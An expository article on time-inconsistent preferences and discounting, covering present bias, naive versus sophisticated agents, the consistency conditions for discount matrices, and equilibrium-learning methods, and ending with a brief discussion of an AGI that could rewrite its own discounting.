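# Time-inconsistent preferences and discounting in AI agents and their oversight

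## Discounting, present bias and changes of mind

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe how people save, borrow and put things off, and computer scientists write it into the goals of programs that learn. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, whether a person or a piece of software. Any agent that discounts is impatient to some degree. Some ways of discounting also make an agent settle on a plan and then, having learned nothing new, prefer something else when the time comes to act. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

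In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that in February almost anyone would choose seven hours of an unpleasant job on April 1 over eight hours on April 15, but that when April 1 arrived, most people would be inclined to put the work off. A manager who based a schedule on the February answer would find it wrong by April. The same would presumably happen to someone who approved the plan of an AI system whose preferences shifted in this way.

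Paul Samuelson proposed the standard model of discounting in 1937 and stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) quote his remark as a warning to theorists of advanced AI who treat the model as part of rationality. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if an agent departs from the model, a plan that is best today may not look best tomorrow, even without new information (as summarized in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, 2026).

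### Three discount functions

A discount function D(t) is the weight an agent gives now to a reward that arrives after a delay of t periods. To value a plan, the agent multiplies each dated reward by its weight and adds up the results:

value now = D(0)·u₀ + D(1)·u₁ + D(2)·u₂ + …

where u₀ is the reward in the present period, u₁ the reward in the next one, and so on. Three shapes of D matter here.

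| Discounting | D(t) | Delay 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | δᵗ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/(1+kt) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Present-biased, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 1 at t = 0, then βδᵗ | 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Under exponential discounting, Samuelson's model, each further period of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. Economists write this factor as δ. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, researchers usually write it as γ.

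The hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then more slowly. With k = 1, the first day of delay halves the weight, while the tenth reduces what is left by only about 9 percent. Psychologists who worked with animals proposed this curve in the 1960s and 1970s. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) recount in *Present Bias* that economists then mostly replaced it with the β, δ form, largely because the mathematics is easier. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised that form in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next, and David Laibson applied it to a single person in the 1990s. The factor β multiplies the weight of everything that is not immediate, so the agent is biased toward the present when β is below 1 and has no such bias when β = 1. The bias affects only choices between now and later, because the agent discounts exponentially between any two future dates.

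O'Donoghue and Rabin use arithmetic to show why a low δ alone is a poor description of an impatient person. Suppose someone cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. Compounded over a year at a constant rate, that gives 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, so the person would care almost 40 times as much about now as about a year from now, which nobody does. An impatience of 0.1 percent a day gives next year a more believable weight of 0.69, but the eighth year must then also count only 0.69 times as much as the seventh, which is again absurd. Any impatience that shows up over a day or a week therefore points to present bias. This argument applies to people, not to software. A designer can set a discount factor of 0.99 per step in a program's objective, and rewards 365 steps away will then count for almost nothing.

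The β, δ form doesn't specify how long "now" lasts. *Present Bias Unconstrained* (Maxted, 2023) collects estimates from laboratory work. One puts the border between now and later at about two hours, and in another, essentially all the discounting occurs within a week. Models of household saving often use periods of a quarter or a year. The choice of period changes the measured present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that if a month of data comes from thirty daily decisions, each with a small present bias, a model that treats the month as one period will show a very large bias. A software agent has no obvious period (it could be one action or one session), so a value of β for such an agent means little without a stated period.

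### From Monday to Tuesday

Miller and Yampolskiy give a simple example of a preference reversal, in which an agent changes its ranking of two dated rewards only because they have come closer. Their agent multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). On Monday, it knows that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday.

On Monday the 16 is one day off and worth 16 × 1/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days off and worth 30 × 1/3 = 10, so the agent wants to wait for the 30. On Tuesday the 16 is immediate and worth 16, while the 30 is one day off and worth 30 × 1/2 = 15. The agent now takes the 16, although nothing has changed except that a day has passed.

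An exponential agent cannot do this. Call the Tuesday reward X and the Wednesday reward Y, and write down when the agent prefers X:

- on Monday, if δX > δ²Y;
- on Tuesday, if X > δY.

Dividing the Monday condition by δ gives the Tuesday condition, so the agent always has the same preference on both days. With 16 and 30, the threshold is δ = 16/30, or about 0.53. An agent with a lower δ is impatient enough to want the 16 on both days, while an agent with a higher δ wants the 30 on both days.

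The choice depends on the ratio between the weights of the two dates. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, states that under exponential discounting the weight at delay t+k divided by the weight at delay t is γᵏ for every t. Under 1/(1+t), the ratio changes with t, so Wednesday weighs two-thirds as much as Tuesday when seen from Monday, but half as much when seen from Tuesday. The agent prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday only if the ratio is above 0.53, so it prefers the 30 on Monday and the 16 on Tuesday. A present-biased agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 makes the same switch, since it compares 8 with 15 on Monday and 16 with 15 on Tuesday.

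Suppose that on Monday somebody offers the hyperbolic agent a contract that locks in the 30. On Monday the 30 is worth 10 to the agent and the 16 is worth only 8, so it should pay up to 2 immediately for the contract. Such a contract is a commitment device, which is anything an agent sets up now to restrict its own later choices or change their payoffs. But the agent will pay only if it predicts that it would otherwise switch to the 16 on Tuesday. If it expects to wait for the 30 anyway, it will see no value in the contract.

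### Knowing one's own bias

Strotz and later Pollak treated a time-inconsistent person as a series of selves, one for each date, each of which makes its own choice and cannot control the next. An early self's choice therefore depends on what it expects later selves to do. A naive agent expects them to follow its present plan. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what they will choose. A partially naive agent knows that it has a present bias but underestimates it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, represent all three cases with a second parameter, β̂, the value of β that the agent expects its later selves to have. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β, a fully naive agent has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive agent has a β̂ between the two.

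Self-knowledge can do harm as well as good, as the best-known example in O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper shows. A person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better every week, from a mediocre one to one with Johnny Depp, so the loss from missing the film is 3, 5, 8 or 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, a loss today counts in full and any later loss counts half. Each Saturday the person can only write now or wait.

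A consistent agent, with β = 1, writes on the first Saturday and pays 3.

On the first Saturday, the naive agent compares a cost of 3 now with a cost of 5 if it writes the report next week, as it plans to. It discounts the 5 by half, to 2.5, so it waits. On the second Saturday it compares 5 with 4, half of 8, and waits again. On the third it compares 8 with 6.5, half of 13, and waits once more. It must then write the report on the last Saturday and miss the best film, at a cost of 13. On the first two Saturdays it wrongly expected to write the report a week later. On the third it expected this correctly and still preferred to wait.

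Working backward shows what the sophisticated agent does. On the third Saturday it would wait, because giving up 8 now is worse than giving up 13 a week later, which feels like 6.5. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore mean giving up 13 at the end, which again feels like 6.5, so it would write the report at once and give up 5. On the first Saturday it foresees this and compares giving up 3 now with giving up 5 next week, which feels like 2.5. It therefore sees the mediocre film and writes the report on the second Saturday.

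The same numbers can also be treated as rewards. The person now has a coupon for one of the four films and no other way to get in. A consistent agent waits for the 13. The naive agent waits on the first two Saturdays, because half of 13 is more than either 3 or 5, but uses the coupon on the third, because 8 is more than 6.5. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 8 on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday, waiting for the 8 would feel like 4, so it would take the 5. It foresees this too on the first Saturday, when waiting for the 5 feels like 2.5, so it goes to the mediocre film, which is worth 3 immediately.

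| Agent | Numbers as costs | Numbers as rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent (β = 1) | date 1, pays 3 | date 4, gets 13 |
| Sophisticated (β = 1/2) | date 2, pays 5 | date 1, gets 3 |
| Naive (β = 1/2) | date 4, pays 13 | date 3, gets 8 |

An agent that knows it is present-biased acts sooner, because it expects its later selves to behave badly and so expects less from waiting. Acting sooner is better when the task is unpleasant but worse when the agent is waiting for a treat that improves over time, because expecting to give in at one point leads it to give in even earlier.

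Even a slight bias can cause large losses. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that no single reward or cost exceeds some amount X, and they measure losses by the preferences of a long-run self that weighs all dates equally. When costs are immediate, a sophisticated agent never loses more than X(1−β)/β, which is a ninth of X for β = 0.9. A naive agent can lose nearly 2X at any β below 1, through a long series of small postponements. When rewards are immediate, the bounds are reversed, and the sophisticated agent can lose nearly everything.

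Self-knowledge does not always help with chores and hurt with treats. The same paper gives an example with rewards of 6, 11 and 21 on three dates and β = 1/2. If the agent may take only one reward, the sophisticated agent takes the 6 and the naive agent takes the 11. If it must take exactly two, the sophisticated agent does better. It knows that if it took the 6, it would take the 11 next and miss the 21. So it waits, which works as a commitment device because only two dates remain for two rewards, and it collects 11 and 21. The naive agent takes the 6, believing it will then hold out for the 21, but takes the 11 instead. The effect of self-knowledge depends on whether foreseeing later misbehavior makes misbehavior now look more or less attractive, which varies with the details of the situation.

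Partial naivety brings surprises of its own. In lecture notes on the model, Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, reruns the four Saturdays with the costs of 3, 5, 8 and 13, a true β of 1/2 and different beliefs β̂:

- with β̂ of 5/8 (0.625) or more, the agent writes the report at date 4, like a fully naive one;
- with β̂ from 8/13 (about 0.615) up to 5/8, it writes at date 1;
- with β̂ below 8/13, it writes at date 2, like a sophisticated one.

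In the narrow middle band, the agent believes that it would skip the second Saturday but write the report on the third. The foreseen cost of 8 feels like 4, which is more than the cost of 3 for writing now, so the agent writes the report at once. A consistent agent would do the same, although this agent acts on a wrong belief. Even in a single fixed example, then, a better forecast of one's own behavior need not lead to better behavior.

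Sarver shows that, for any given task, an agent whose β̂ is close enough to β acts as a sophisticated one would. But for any gap between β̂ and β, however small, there is some task on which the agent procrastinates badly. Suppose β = 0.5, β̂ = 0.6 and the task's cost grows by 80 percent each period. Next period's cost feels like 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times the present one, so the agent waits. It believes this ratio will be 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 next period, so it expects to act then. But when next period comes, the ratio is again 0.9, and the agent waits again. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that economists who assume full sophistication may reach wrong conclusions even if people are mostly sophisticated. They add that a choice of tasks makes procrastination worse, because an agent that would have done a good task promptly may drop it for a better but more laborious one, and then never start.

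Timing alone is a poor guide to whether an agent is present-biased. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a sophisticated agent that writes a paper on Friday, although Saturday would suit it better, because it knows that on Saturday it would put the work off until Sunday. It acts before an unbiased agent would. Maxted finds, in a model of saving, that a sophisticated agent and a naive one with a different β can spend the same amounts, so it will rarely be possible to tell them apart from spending records. Some choices do reveal the bias. Suppose acting at date 1 brings no reward and a later cost of 1, acting at date 2 brings a reward of 5 and a later cost of 8, and acting at date 3 brings a reward of 1 and no cost. A sophisticated agent with β = 1/2 acts at date 1 to keep its next self from acting at date 2. A consistent agent would never do that, since date 3 brings a larger reward at no cost.

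### What "discounting" refers to in AI

All of the above assumes an agent with a known discount function. In AI, "discounting" can refer to a factor in a training objective, a weight inferred from choices, or a limit on how far ahead a system plans. A finding about one may not apply to the others.

A discount factor in a training objective is a number that a designer picks. The learning program adjusts itself to maximize its total reward, with the reward at step t weighted by γᵗ. *Decoupling Time and Risk* lists these reasons for setting γ below 1: a real preference for earlier reward, uncertainty about when the task will end, and smaller errors in learning from distant rewards. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that the uncertainty can be represented by treating γ as the chance that the agent survives each step, so γ = 0.99 fits an agent that expects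 to last about 100 steps. Reducing learning errors has nothing to do with anybody's preferences. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), neural network programs generally perform more stably with a lower factor than with γ = 1, even on tasks whose stated objective includes no discounting. So a γ of 0.99 in the code does not show that the designer cares less about later results, and still less that the finished program will turn down 30 tomorrow for 16 today.

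A discount rate inferred from choices describes behavior. The researcher offers an agent pairs of dated rewards, records its choices and looks for the discount weights that fit them. If an agent discounts hyperbolically and is indifferent between 16 now and 30 tomorrow, then k = 30/16 − 1 = 0.875 per day. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, which estimates preferences from data, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which takes the objective as given and looks for the best way to act on it. In those terms, k is an estimate of the agent's preferences, while the discount factor γ is part of the objective it was given, even when both numbers concern the same program.

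A single choice between now and later cannot separate β from δ. As O'Donoghue and Rabin explain, that also requires choices between two future dates. Using money as the reward creates another problem. Someone who can borrow and lend freely should take whichever payment is worth more at the market interest rate, and borrow if short of cash, so their choices reveal the interest rate and nothing about their impatience. For that reason, some experimenters have switched from payments to unpleasant work. A researcher can also compute a k for an agent whose choices follow no discount curve. This is a real concern with language models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that for most of the models it tested, the fitted choices lacked the regular shape that discounting predicts.

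An agent's planning horizon is how many steps ahead it counts consequences at all. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between temporal preference, which is how much an agent's valuation of an outcome depends on when it occurs, and time horizon, which is the future moment at which someone judges the results. For example, a bond that pays in ten years cannot meet the deadline of an investor who needs the money within five, so choosing it is not a sign of patience.

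Computing power often limits how far ahead an agent plans. A chess program that searches ten moves deep stops there because going further takes too long. It still behaves as if it gave weight 1 to everything fewer than H steps away and weight 0 to everything beyond, which Lattimore and Hutter classify as an extreme form of discounting. This can produce reversals opposite to those of present bias, with the agent becoming more patient as the rewards get closer. Suppose an agent's horizon covers only today and tomorrow, and it can have either 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it plans to take the 16, because Wednesday is beyond its horizon. On Tuesday its horizon includes Wednesday, so it waits for the 30. If the cutoff is instead a fixed date, such as the end of Wednesday, the 30 counts in full on both days and the agent never changes its plan.

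## An agent that postpones forever

Suppose an agent can stop at any step t and collect a reward of t/(t+1), so it gets 1/2 for stopping at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3. It gets no reward for continuing and no further reward after stopping. Lattimore and Hutter use this problem to show how badly a time-inconsistent agent can do. Their agent has a planning horizon of two steps, so it gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next one and ignores all later rewards.

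At step 1 the agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at step 2, and continues, planning to stop at step 2. When it gets there, step 3 is within its horizon, and the agent compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at step 3. It continues again, planning to stop at step 3. The next reward is always slightly larger than the current one, so the agent never stops and earns nothing.

A longer horizon doesn't help. An agent that counts 100 steps plans at step 1 to stop at step 100, then at step 2 to stop at step 101, and so on, so it never stops. In this problem, the only agent in the family that gets any reward is the one that counts only the current step, which stops immediately and gets 1/2.

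An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 sees the following values at step 1:

| Stop at step | Reward | Weight | Value at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.9 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.81 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.729 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 0.656 | 0.547 |

The agent plans to stop at step 3. At step 2 it prefers to wait, because stopping at step 3 is worth 0.675 and stopping now is worth 0.667. At step 3 it stops as planned, because stopping is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.72. A more patient agent waits longer but also stops. With γ = 0.999 it stops at step 31, because one more step of waiting would then raise the reward by less than 0.1 percent. Even a hyperbolic agent stops eventually, since no reward here exceeds 1 and a reward one step away is worth only 1/(1+k) of the same reward now. The endless delay comes from a horizon that moves with the agent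 and gives every step inside it the same weight.

Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have the same kind of horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think it seldom causes serious problems, presumably because few strategic games have rewards arranged like this.

### Which weights keep an agent to its plan

So far the weight of a reward has depended only on its delay. Lattimore and Hutter let it depend on the agent's age as well. At step s, the agent gives weight d(s, t) to a reward at step t. Each step s has its own list of weights, and the lists together form the discount matrix. The agent values plans at step s in the usual way, using the list for that step.

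Here are three such matrices. Each cell lists the weights on rewards at steps 1 to 4, with a dash for steps already past.

| Agent is at step | Moving horizon of two steps | Fixed end after step 3 | Exponential, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 |
| 2 | –, 1, 1, 0 | –, 1, 1, 0 | –, 1, 0.9, 0.81 |
| 3 | –, –, 1, 1 | –, –, 1, 0 | –, –, 1, 0.9 |

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when each later list is a rescaling of the first. For every step s there must be a positive number α(s) such that

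d(s, t) = α(s)·d(1, t) for all t from s onward.

The exponential agent meets this condition. At step 2 its weights on steps 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which are the weights it had at step 1 divided by 0.9. The agent with a fixed end also meets it, with α(s) = 1 throughout. The agent with a moving horizon does not, because it gives step 3 a weight of 0 at step 1 and a weight of 1 at step 2, and no rescaling turns 0 into 1.

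One direction of the proof is short. If the weights at step s are α(s) times the original ones, the value of every plan from that point on is α(s) times its value under the original weights. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number preserves their order, so the agent at step s picks the plan it would have picked for that situation at the start.

For the other direction, suppose the agent must choose between a reward r₁ at any future date and a reward r₂ at any later one, with the rewards set so that at step 1 it is indifferent between them. If at step s it weighs the two dates in a different ratio, it will prefer one of the rewards, and a small change to one of them can make its strict preference at step 1 the opposite of its preference at step s. (The 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday in the earlier example are such a pair.) A consistent agent must therefore keep the same ratio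 between any two dates as it ages. Because the pairs of dates overlap, the whole later list must equal the first list multiplied by a single factor.

Strotz's result of 1955 follows in two lines. Suppose the weight depends on the delay alone, as it did for Strotz. Then the weight at step 2 on a reward at step t+1 equals the weight at step 1 on a reward at step t, because the delay is the same:

d(2, t+1) = d(1, t).

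If the weight depends on delay alone, then d(2, t+1) = d(1, t). Consistency also requires d(2, t+1) = α(2)·d(1, t+1). Together these give d(1, t+1) = d(1, t)/α(2), so each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, γ = 1/α(2). Exponential discounting is therefore the only consistent discounting in which the weight depends on delay alone.

An agent whose weights may change with age has many more options. Any list of weights is consistent if the designer fixes each weight to a calendar date. In the stopping problem, an agent that counts steps 1 to 10 equally and nothing afterwards plans to stop at step 10 and does so, earning a reward of 10/11. But somebody has to know the agent's lifetime in advance. Another option is power discounting, which gives a reward at step t the weight t^(−β), where β is a fixed exponent above 1, not the present-bias factor. Such an agent grows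 more patient with age, because the weights of two dates a fixed distance apart become more alike.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) builds on this, extending its results from exponential discounting to other schemes that give each date a fixed weight, provided the weights shrink fast enough. At each step, its agent divides the weighted rewards still to come by the sum of the remaining weights. This rescaling doesn't change the agent's choices.

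### Procrastination in a simulation

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated agents with exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting. The agents knew their environment completely, so learning could not explain a change of plan. At each step an agent could take a reward of 4, or follow a path that gave no reward for five steps and 1000 on the sixth. Taking the 4 sent it back to the start of the path. Over 200 steps, always following the path earned 33,000 and always taking the 4 earned 792. The researchers recorded the agent's plan at every step and counted its next action as inconsistent if it departed from that plan.

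The exponential agents always kept to their plans. Those with γ of 0.4 or less took the 4 every time, and those with γ of 0.6 or more followed the path. At 0.5 the agent sometimes did one and sometimes the other, which Lamont and colleagues attributed to small errors in its search when both options were worth nearly the same.

The researchers tested hyperbolic agents with k from 1 to 3. At k = 1.8, all 200 of the agent's choices were inconsistent. At every step it planned to take the 4 once more and then set off for the 1000, but it then took the 4 again. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating". The agents kept to their plans at all the other values tested.

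A hand calculation with k = 9 produces the same behavior:

- setting off at once is worth 1000/(1 + 9×5) = 21.7;
- taking the 4 first and setting off at the next step is worth 4 + 1000/(1 + 9×6) = 22.2;
- taking the 4 twice before setting off is worth 4 + 0.4 + 15.6 = 20.0.

The agent therefore takes the 4 and plans to leave at the next step, but there it faces the same three numbers, so it keeps postponing forever. In the stopping problem, by contrast, the gain from waiting shrinks at each step, so a hyperbolic agent eventually stops waiting.

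The paper's values of k are harder to accept because they conflict with its own formula. At k = 1.8, the formula gives a value of 100 for setting off at once and about 89 for waiting a step, so the agent should have left immediately. A larger k should also make an agent less patient, yet the simulated agents followed the path only when k was above 1.8. Lamont and colleagues do not explain these discrepancies. Their agents searched by sampling possible futures instead of calculating every one, and the search settings may be the cause. The simulation illustrates endless postponement in a running program well, but it does not reliably show how steep the discounting must be to cause it.

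The power agent, with an exponent of 1.01, took the 4 for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two rewards, and finally followed the path every time, for a total reward of 15,412. Its choices matched its plans throughout. This order fits an agent that grows more patient. But by the formula, the distant 1000 was already worth about 164 at the first step, far more than 4, so the search may again have undervalued it.

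### What a small inconsistency can cost

No real program matches its intended weights perfectly, because computers round numbers and most planners cut off their search at some point. Lattimore and Hutter therefore ask how much an agent can lose if its weights are only nearly consistent.

They measure the loss, or regret, by the weights the agent has at step 1. It is the value of the best plan at that step minus the value of what happens when the agent replans at every step, each time by its current weights and as though it would keep to the result. This is how a naive agent behaves. The distance D(s, u) between two lists of weights is the sum of the absolute differences between them, over all the dates that both lists cover. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

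regret ≤ ε + D(1, t) + [D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t−1, t)],

where t is the first step at which the best original plan has no more than ε of value left to deliver. In words, the agent loses at most the sum of all the small shifts in its weights from one step to the next, plus the total shift between the first step and step t, plus a remainder that can be made as small as one likes by choosing a later t.

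Rescaling a list changes no choices but does change D, so it makes sense to put the lists on a common scale before using the bound. Take a present-biased agent with β = 0.99 and δ = 0.9. From one step to the next its weights change, apart from the scale, only for the step that has just become the present, to which it no longer applies β. The shifts add up to

(1 − β)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.01 × 9 = 0.09,

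while the most the agent could earn in total is worth about 9.9. A slight present bias therefore costs this agent less than 1 percent of that total in any environment.

With δ = 0.999, the same sum is almost ten times the largest possible single reward. That is still small compared with a lifetime of steady rewards, but on a task with one large payoff, the bound no longer rules out losing all of it. The result is therefore consistent with O'Donoghue and Rabin's finding that even a slight bias can severely harm a naive agent. Each postponement does little harm, and the total depends on how many postponements carry significant weight under the agent's own discounting.

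The bound is small for deep searches. For an exponential planner with γ = 0.9 that looks only 50 steps ahead, it is about 0.1, out of a possible total of almost 10. At 100 steps it is about 0.0005. For the agent with the two-step horizon and no discounting inside it, the bound is 4, which is useless because that agent expected only 2/3.

Lattimore and Hutter omit the proof of the bound for lack of space, but they show that it cannot be much tighter. In their example, an agent gives a small weight to every future step up to some end date and no weight to the current step. It can switch at any time to a course that yields a reward of nearly 1 at every step, and slightly more the later it switches. Since the agent gives no weight to the current reward, it always prefers to switch one step later. It ends up with a single reward, though its first plan would have earned one at almost every step,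 and its regret nearly equals the bound.

### A game among selves

All the agents described so far choose as if their later selves would cooperate. Lattimore and Hutter also consider a sophisticated agent, which knows its whole discount matrix. They treat its situation as a game with one player per step. Each player chooses a single action and judges the entire sequence of rewards by its own list of weights.

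In their example, the agent at step 1 weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. At step 1, it can either take a reward of 4 and finish, or receive 1 and choose again at step 2. At step 2, it can take either 3 immediately or 1 followed by 3 at step 3.

| Course | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at step 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
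| Go on, then take the 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait for the 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues at step 1, expecting 9. At step 2 it takes the immediate 3, because 9 is now more than 6, and ends up with 5 by its original weights. An agent that knows its weights works backward, sees that continuing would lead to 5, and finishes immediately for 8. It still misses the 9, so at step 1 it would give up as much as 1 unit of value for a commitment device that made it wait at step 2.

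Game theorists call a policy like this a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It specifies an action for every possible history, including those that will never occur. At each history, the player whose turn it is cannot do better, judged by its own weights, by changing its action while the other players follow the policy. If the game has a last step, the players can find such a policy by working backward from it, as above.

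Solving a game backward requires a last step, which an agent that acts forever doesn't have. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations and rewards far enough in the future hardly matter. They first change the environment so that it gives no rewards after some step t, and solve that shorter game backward. Repeating this for later and later t gives a sequence of policies. Because the agent has finitely many actions at each history, some of these policies agree over longer and longer histories and so converge to a limit. This limit is an equilibrium of the original game, because any gain from deviating would have to come from rewards too distant to matter.

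Lattimore and Hutter use a variant of their example to show that there may be no fixed set of weights under which an equilibrium policy is the best plan. If the immediate reward of 3 at step 2 is cut to 1, the agent would wait at step 2, so at step 1 it can safely go on and collect 9. With the reward left at 3, it finishes at step 1 instead. An agent that maximized value under one fixed set of weights would never reject a course because a reward along it had grown, but a sophisticated agent does so whenever the larger reward would tempt a later self.

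A game can also have more than one equilibrium, and the stopping problem with a two-step horizon has exactly two. If the agent expects to stop at the next step, it waits, because the next reward is larger. If it expects to continue at the next step, waiting brings nothing within its horizon, so it stops now. In equilibrium, the agent's plan must therefore alternate between stopping and continuing. In one equilibrium, it plans to stop at every odd step, so it stops at step 1 and gets 1/2. In the other, it plans to stop at every even step, so it stops at step 2 and gets 2/3. Both rewards are larger than the zero it earns without self-knowledge.

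The agent moves first at step 1 and could choose the equilibrium that yields 2/3, but this works only if its later selves expect the same equilibrium. Working backward from an artificial end date doesn't determine which equilibrium to choose, because an even end date leads to 2/3 and an odd one to 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter found surprisingly little research on how players should choose among equilibria, and they see this problem as another reason to give an agent consistent weights.

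### Learning an equilibrium

Ordinary reinforcement learning depends on a shortcut that calculates an action's value today as today's reward plus γ times the value the agent will assign tomorrow to its new position. Under non-exponential discounting, the agent will weigh later rewards differently tomorrow than it does today, so the shortcut gives the wrong value today.

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, propose backward policy iteration for problems with a known last step. The algorithm starts with any policy and revises it from the last step to the first. At each step and in each situation, it calculates what every action would be worth to the agent at that moment if the agent's later selves followed the policy as just revised. It keeps separate estimates of what each later reward is worth from the standpoint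 of each earlier date. It changes an action only if another is strictly better, and stops when a complete pass changes nothing.

Lesmana and Pun prove that, with finitely many situations and actions, the program always stops and the final policy is an equilibrium. If it picks the best available action each time, it needs only two passes, the second of which confirms the result of the first. They also derive versions that learn from sampled experience and test them on an investment problem in which the investor wants a high average return but dislikes variance. This investor is also time-inconsistent, for reasons unrelated to discounting.

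The strict-improvement rule prevents endless revision. Two actions may be equally good to the agent on Tuesday but not to the agent on Monday. If the program switched freely between them, it would have to revise Monday's choice each time and might never finish. Even with the rule, there can be multiple equilibria, some of which may perform better than others, and which one the program reaches can depend on how it chooses among actions.

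Researchers disagree about whether an equilibrium is the right target. Several learning algorithms for non-exponential discounting calculate the plan that looks best at the start. In *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023) object that the agent will later abandon such a plan. Lesmana and Pun add that a program acting on a person's behalf should keep its plan open to review as circumstances change, and that an equilibrium plan survives such a review. The objection is presumably weaker when a designer can store the original plan and make the software execute it unchanged. Lattimore and Hutter themselves say that it isn't always clear that players should follow an equilibrium.

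The policies in Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorem can depend on the entire history. Programs usually use simpler policies that depend only on the current situation. Bayraktar and colleagues point out that, without a last step, an equilibrium in these simpler policies may not exist if the agent must choose a definite action each time. They prove that one does exist, under fairly general conditions, if the agent may randomize. An exponential agent never needs to randomize for this purpose, because a definite policy can always do as well.

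*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) gives a small example that shows why randomizing is needed. An agent is in a state with a penalty of 2 per step. Leaving adds a penalty of 4, after which there are no more penalties. The agent weights a penalty n steps away by ½·0.99ⁿ + ½·0.01ⁿ, which is 1 for the current step, 0.5 for the next and about 1 percent less for each step after that. This is nearly the same as present bias with β = 1/2 and δ = 0.99.

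If the agent expects to leave at the next step, waiting costs it 0.5 × (2 + 4) = 3, which is less than the 4 for leaving now, so it waits. If it expects never to leave, the future costs add up to about 99, so it leaves at once. Neither "leave" nor "wait" can be the policy for every step, because expecting to do one later gives the agent a reason to do the other now. In equilibrium, the agent leaves with a probability of a little under one half at each step, which makes waiting cost about 4, the same as leaving.

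Cao and Wang then apply a standard procedure for finding the equilibrium. The program starts with a guess about how the later selves will behave, calculates the best response, assigns that response to all the later selves, and repeats. A small bonus for randomness keeps the responses from being all-or-nothing. Even so, the program never finds the equilibrium, although there is only one. If the later selves will leave promptly, the value of remaining is about −3.04, and the best response is to wait. If they will wait, the value is about −51, and the best response is to leave. The program alternates between the two forever, even when it starts close to the equilibrium, because each round moves it further away. An agent that knows its own weights exactly may therefore still fail to settle on a consistent policy.

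The procedure does work when the agent discounts the future heavily enough. Cao and Wang prove that the error then shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round, and they confirm this on an example with six states and discount factors of 0.85 and 0.10 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. A smaller bonus for randomness brings the solution closer to an equilibrium of the original problem, but the proof then requires heavier discounting to guarantee that the procedure converges.

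## A general AI that could rewrite its own discounting

A program that can edit its own code need not keep the discount weights it started with. Miller and Yampolskiy ask what an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, would do if it knew that its later selves would reject its plans. They knew of no earlier model of a time-inconsistent agent that could give up something to make itself consistent, probably because people can seldom change their own preferences much.

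Miller and Yampolskiy first argue that a rational AGI could still have time-inconsistent preferences. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank any two options, its rankings never run in a circle, and it picks the option it ranks highest. The agent that chooses between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday meets this standard on both Monday and Tuesday, because the definition doesn't require its rankings on the two days to match. They compare the agent's Monday and Tuesday selves to two people with different tastes, who can disagree without either being irrational.

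If programmers choose an AGI's preferences, Miller and Yampolskiy urge them to use a time-consistent discount function. If the AGI takes its preferences from human brains, it could take on human inconsistency too. If its preferences emerge unplanned from its code, they write, it will "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are.

### Counting discount functions

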